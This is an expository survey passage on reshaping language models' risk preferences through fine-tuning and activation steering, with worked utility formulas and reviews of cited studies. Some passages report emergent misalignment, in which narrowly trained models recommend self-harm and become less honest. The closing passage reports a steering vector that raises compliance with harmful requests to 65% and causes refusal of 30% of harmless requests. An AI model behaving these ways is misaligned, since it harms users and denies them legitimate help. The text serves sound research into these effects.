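### A simulated citizen assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's whole ranking of outcomes instead of a few preference parameters. They had Llama 3.3 (70B) play American citizens whose age, job, income and other details came from census data. On average, half were Democrats and half were Republicans. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was better. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the votes. If four of the six citizens preferred outcome A, for example, the model's target probability for A was two thirds. A second term in the loss kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

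On 2,550 questions held out from training, the model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported a rise from 41.7% to 79.6%. The assembly in that version also had a discussion phase, which the later version doesn't mention, so the two sets of figures may measure agreement with different targets.

The test again stays close to the training data. The questions used only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. In most test questions, the model therefore compared two outcomes it had seen in training but not as a pair.

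Mazeika and colleagues mapped models by their preferences on 150 policy proposals and found that the trained model had moved away from the cluster of left-leaning language models. They call the reduction in bias visible on the map but don't quantify it. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked how often the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility. That share fell from 36.6% before training to 30.0% after. They say the link between utilities and choices mostly survived, but the new utilities predicted the model's answers to these questions less well than the old ones had.

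Later work questions whether such utilities belong to the model as a whole. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries changed with the deployment context, and it extends the test to utilities like those in Mazeika and colleagues' work. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and when the questions followed long software-engineering logs. Those checks used models that had not been retrained to change their utilities, so they leave open whether rewritten utilities would be as stable. Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities didn't affect the quality of a model's work, which is another reason not to assume that rewriting them would change how hard it tries.

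### Training on a description

A model can also be trained from a written description of the preferences instead of from choices. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, including the exact utility function they wanted. They put the description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained another copy to match the first copy's word probabilities without it. The training questions were open-ended decisions about topics such as personal finance and charity grants. None were two-option menus with numerical probabilities, so the menus in the test were a new format.

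When the decision format changed, the best versions of two Qwen models made the choice the target utility function recommends in 90% and 95% of cases. Versions trained directly on menus did so in 46% to 57%. But for two Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma also rejected every favorable gamble near the point of indifference, so it had become more cautious than the target utility function.

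The Gemma models' risk aversion transferred from money to hours of computing time, but less strongly to lives saved and to money for another person. The weaker transfer isn't necessarily a failure, because the description covered only resources the model itself controlled. A developer who wanted a cautious adviser for clients would still have to check whether the model is cautious on their behalf.

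Training also made all four models more inclined to prefer rewards that come soon. The target utility function contains no discount factor, so it gives no reason to expect this change.

### How far narrow training spreads

Other experiments deliberately looked for wider effects. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. A typical example, described in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), is choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. When asked to describe their attitude to lotteries, the models answered "risk-seeking". In the other, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights on each option's attributes. The model could then report those weights accurately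 without seeing its own choices.

Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behavior gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by recommending self-harm. Betley and colleagues first found it in models trained to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result with GPT-4o and found a stronger effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including personal finance.

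The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 (70B) on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for OLMo 3 (7B) after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from less than 5%. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data.

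Mixing in ordinary conversations seems to limit the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, but half of the training data was ordinary chat. Only one of the six, a Qwen 3 (8B) trained on risky financial advice, became noticeably misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

These rates don't show how often lowering a model's β would make it misaligned. Risky financial advice harms the person who receives it, so a model trained on it may learn to be careless about people as well as to tolerate variance. Choosing the riskier of two portfolios harms nobody. A direct test would need two training datasets with the same gambles, one presenting them as the model's own choices and the other as advice to a client who had asked for safety.

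The effects of training can also spread in beneficial ways. Lu and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4o scored 0.22 before fine-tuning on prisoner's dilemmas and 0.84 after, while accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. They trained two copies but report only one score. They also had no control copy trained on equally careful reasoning about something else, so the improvement may have nothing to do with either utility function.

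### A real trait or a loss of control?

A defender of preference training could welcome much of this, because a model that calls itself risk-seeking after training on gambles has learned more than which letter to pick. A critic could reply that the developer set out to change one preference parameter and also changed the model's patience, personality or honesty.

They can both be right. If a model's portfolio choices, impatience and self-descriptions all depend partly on a general cautiousness, then training that increases this cautiousness changes a real trait, and the effect carries over to new tasks. For the same reason, the training can't change β alone. Training that affected only choices from portfolio menus would have no side effects, but it also wouldn't support premise 5.

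A developer can predict the changes from training if the utility function implies them. Suppose training raises β from 0.004 to 0.008, and the model must then decide whether to insure a household that has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its wealth. Insurance costs 4.9% of that wealth. Going without has an expected return of −4% and an R of 160, while insuring gives a certain −4.9% and an R of 24. The household should insure if β is above 0.9/136, or about 0.0066. Before testing, the developer can therefore predict that the model will switch from declining the policy to favoring it. A correct prediction would be good evidence that β itself had changed.

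The formula can't predict how much more a risk-averse model will prefer immediate rewards, so a developer has to measure that after each round of training. It is a worse problem for prediction when a model chooses 10 points over 15, because the formula covers that choice but predicts it incorrectly.

Adding ordinary chat to the training data might limit the unwanted changes, but it could also weaken the transfer the developer wants. To find the right mixture, the developer would have to measure both effects as the share of chat increases, for instance by giving each version of the model the insurance question and a set of choices between sooner and later rewards.

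## Steering by changing a model's internal activations

Buchanan and Foster's method requires another training run for each new target value of β. A program can instead add a steering vector to the activations at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute the logits from the changed activations. The vector's strength is adjustable, and a negative strength pushes the model in the opposite direction. A developer could in principle use one vector to reach many values of β and switch it off afterwards.

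Most vectors come from contrasting two sets of text, as Cook and colleagues' did. For risk, a researcher might contrast words such as "gamble" and "peril" with words such as "guarantee" and "prudence". The resulting vector captures whatever distinguishes the two lists, which may relate more to talking about danger than to choosing under risk. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors had this problem, since they changed how models described themselves but had no more effect on the models' play than random vectors did.

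Researchers can also use measured preferences to find a steering direction. They score many options based on the model's choices, then look for the direction in the activations that best predicts those scores. This way, they don't have to guess which words express the preference. But activations can contain information that later layers don't use, so steering along a direction that predicts choices may not change them.

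### A vector built from risky choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a vector this way for Gemma 2 (9B). They used gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, and the program replaced the rejected one with a new one drawn at random. They repeated this 3,000 times without showing the model its earlier choices.

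The sequence returns more often to gambles the model is more likely to choose. If the model chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1, each gamble's long-run share is proportional to exp(κV), so a gamble that scores one logit higher should appear about 2.7 times as often. This technique is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo and gives a score for every gamble without assuming a formula for V.

Next, the researchers prompted the model to rate each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression that predicts a gamble's score from those activations and used the coefficients as the vector. For comparison, they built another vector from the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble, and a third from contrasting lists of words about risk and safety.

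The researchers tested the vectors on four choices. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. Both vectors built from the model's answers about gambles made the model choose the gamble more often at positive strengths and less often at negative ones, while the word-list vector had little effect. The researchers show the size of the shifts only in a chart. They picked the best layer for each vector using the same four choices, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would be on new choices.

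The method also changed how the model rated the danger of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The choice-based vector changed these ratings more than the word-list vector did. It worked best at layer 8 for the ratings and layer 39 for the choices. Each layer has its own vector, so the same vector does not necessarily control both.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. If steering makes a model rate bungee jumping as less dangerous, it has changed the model's estimate of the danger, and the model could take more risks without becoming more tolerant of them. The gamble scores are ambiguous too, because almost any chooser likes a 90% chance of $100, whatever its β. The vector may therefore partly represent how good a gamble looks.

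The smaller Gemma 2 (2B) chose the gamble every time in all four tests, and none of the vectors made a noticeable difference. The 9B model's preferences didn't resemble the predictions of either expected utility or prospect theory, so a single risk-aversion parameter might describe them poorly.

### A direction that decides between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects, though for a different kind of preference. They gave Gemma 3 (27B) pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the utilities, and used its weights as the steering vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87, or 0.83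 when the probe's training data included no tasks on the same topic.

To steer a choice, the researchers added the vector to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it from those on the other's. Over the range of strengths they report, Gemma's chance of choosing the steered task went from about 1% to 99%. The largest strength was 6% of the average size of the activations, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They ran all 150 pairs in both orders, so a preference for whichever task came first can't explain the result. They chose the reported range after seeing the results, partly because stronger steering made the text less coherent.

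Steering only one of the two tasks moved the probability by about 50 percentage points. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma reject it almost every time, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them.

The direction can control choices, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of cases. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. They say the simplest explanation is that many other directions also contribute to the choice.

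### The same direction under different personas

Gilg and colleagues found the vector using Gemma's default assistant character, then applied it while the model played six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. On average, steering both tasks moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%. Steering could make the sadist choose a helpful task, which suggests that the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

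The probe also predicted each persona's preferences better than the assistant's own utilities did, but not always well. For example, the sadist's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and at 0.24 with the probe's predictions. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper says only that some preference information transfers.

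Results were much weaker on Qwen 3.5 (122B). The probe predicted Qwen's utilities even better than Gemma's, yet steering at a similar strength moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering moved them by only 5 to 17 points. That pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the predictions of the probe trained on the original model had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's utilities. A probe did transfer to some degree across eleven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), but a developer who fine-tunes a model would still need to test its steering vectors again.

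### A new exchange rate or a bonus for one answer

A vector that produces more safe choices has not necessarily raised β. It may have raised κ, or simply added a bonus to the safer option regardless of the numbers. The logit-gap formula can separate these possibilities if it includes a term for the bonus:

gap in favor of the safer portfolio = b + κ(βΔR − Δμ)

Here b is the bonus, and ΔR and Δμ are the riskier portfolio's R and μ minus the safer one's. Raising β by 0.001 adds κ × 0.001 × ΔR to the gap, so the effect grows with the difference in risk. Raising b by a given amount adds the same amount to the gap on every menu.

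Suppose a model starts with a κ of 0.5, a β of 0.004 and no bonus. The table shows how often it picks the safer portfolio before steering and after each of three changes. The table describes each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation.

| Safer and riskier portfolios | Before | β rises to 0.006 | κ rises to 0.98 | b rises to 1.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8%, 15% and 10%, 35% | 74% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
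| 5%, 10% and 15%, 45% | 32% | 80% | 19% | 57% |
| 5%, 10% and 12%, 20% | 7% | 10% | 1% | 16% |

Testing only the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios would not distinguish the three changes, but testing the other menus would. On the menu with the 15% return, the model now usually picks the safer portfolio if β has changed, and picks the riskier one more often than before if κ has changed.

To run the test, a researcher would leave the vector on, read the logit gaps on many menus, and estimate b, κ and β together. Showing each menu in both orders cancels a bonus for the letter A, but not a bonus for the safer portfolio, because that bonus follows the portfolio when the order changes. Buchanan and Foster's regression has a constant for option A but none for the safer option. If the vector had only added the bonus of 1.04, fitting just κ and β to the top two menus would give β = 0.0049 and κ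 = 0.69, even though neither had changed.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Gilg and colleagues re-estimated a utility function while applying the steering vector. Gilg and colleagues' intervention looks like a bonus, because it raises the model's preference for whichever task the researchers select and lowers its preference for the other. This controls a particular choice but doesn't show that the model now trades off the features of tasks differently.

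In the tests that Zhu and colleagues ran, the alternative to the gamble was always a sure amount, so a general preference for gambling could explain the results. Their sample prompt also lists the gamble as option A. If they used that order throughout, a preference for the letter A would have the same effect. Repeating the 3,000 choices with the vector on would help because both options in those choices are gambles. A general preference for gambling would cancel out, and a different pattern of choices would suggest that the vector had changed the model's tradeoff.

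*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steers a feature labeled "risk-aversion" and sets the strength by its estimated effect on the log odds of a single choice between two options, which makes the size of the effect on that choice predictable. But we can't tell from one menu whether the effect comes from β, κ or a bonus, so the same strength could have a very different effect on another menu.

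Cook and colleagues did re-estimate the discount factor under their control vectors, but the choices couldn't separate patience from a willingness to gamble. The closest test of slope against constant is in *Sparks of Rationality*, which fitted choice curves to Qwen 3 (4B) before and after inducing emotions. In the choices between a gamble and a sure amount, the formula was

log odds of gambling = κ × (gamble's expected payoff − sure amount) + b

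The model almost never gambled when given a prompt that induced fear, however good the odds. A fear vector made it gamble less, but it still responded to the expected payoff. This formula assumes that utility equals money, so it has no β, and any increase in risk aversion has to appear as a change in κ or b.

The researchers also fitted a curved utility function. The fear vector increased the risk aversion implied by the curve, and the effect grew smoothly with the vector's strength. Predictable steering requires this kind of graded response. However, if the fit left out the constant, a general reluctance to gamble could produce the same result.

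Another test offered gambles with even chances of a gain or a loss and estimated a weight on each, plus a constant. Under the fear vector, the model required an extra gain before it would accept any loss. *Sparks of Rationality* interprets this as greater sensitivity to losses, but the extra gain is a fixed amount, reflected in the constant rather than in the weight on each dollar lost. The fear prompt made the model reject every gamble, so its loss aversion couldn't be estimated. No study discussed here estimated β, κ and a bonus for the safer option together after steering.

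### Predicting when a vector will fail

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still push the model the wrong way in many cases. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 (7B) on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering lowered the probability of the intended answer for roughly a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites similar figures of 30% to 50% from earlier work by Tan and colleagues.

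Each steering vector is an average of many differences between pairs of activations. Braun found that a vector tends to work when the individual differences point in much the same direction as their average, and tends to fail when they point in many directions. A developer can check this before steering.

Braun also found that steering had larger effects, and moved answers in the wrong direction less often, when the activations for the two kinds of answer were farther apart along the vector. Braun measures this separation by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread. If the averages are −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and the groups hardly overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1, and they overlap heavily.

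Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but were similarly unreliable. Braun concludes that a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviors.

A vector that raises β should have uneven effects, shifting the gap five times as far when ΔR is 2,000 as when it is 400. Some cases where steering moves choices in the wrong direction could also come from a change in κ, which in the table above makes safe choices more common on one menu and less common on the other two. Comparing the shifts with ΔR and Δμ would show whether they follow the formula or vary without a pattern.

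### New tasks and several vectors at once

A vector may also work less well on a task unlike the ones used to build it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It built the vectors from answers to short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails. Many preferences came through much less strongly in the new tasks, although tweet style came through more strongly. Different language models judged the two settings on different scales, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

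Adding a second steering vector lowered the average expression of each preference by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the combination method. The methods that kept the text coherent lowered it by at least 20 points. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles.

These figures are for writing style rather than a tradeoff between return and risk, so we can't directly predict from them how β would change. But a developer who wanted to set both risk aversion and inequality aversion would face the same problem and have to re-estimate both parameters with both vectors switched on.

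### Damage to other abilities

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 steering methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how clearly each method made a target concept appear in the text and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation method beat their main prompting method on the target without causing more damage overall. On the 9B model, one of the strongest activation methods raised the target score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range.

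The damage generally grew with the strength of the steering, and it was often greater when the prompts were in another language. The table compares two ways of steering the 2B model, prompting and using a vector built from the difference between average activations. Both scores run from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain on the target, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages |
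| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

In the other languages, the steered answers drifted much further from what the user had asked. A developer who checked only the target would miss this, because by that measure the vector worked equally well in every language.

The comparison covers concepts in open-ended text, so a steering vector might do better against prompting when the model makes a single choice between portfolios. Developers can also adjust the strength of activation methods continuously, and some weak interventions improved other abilities.

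The vector that controlled Gemma 3's choice of task also affected whether it complied with requests. When Gilg and colleagues applied the vector to whole prompts at a strength of 0.05, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. At −0.05, it refused 30% of harmless requests that it had previously always carried out. Both strengths are within the range they used to steer its choices between tasks.
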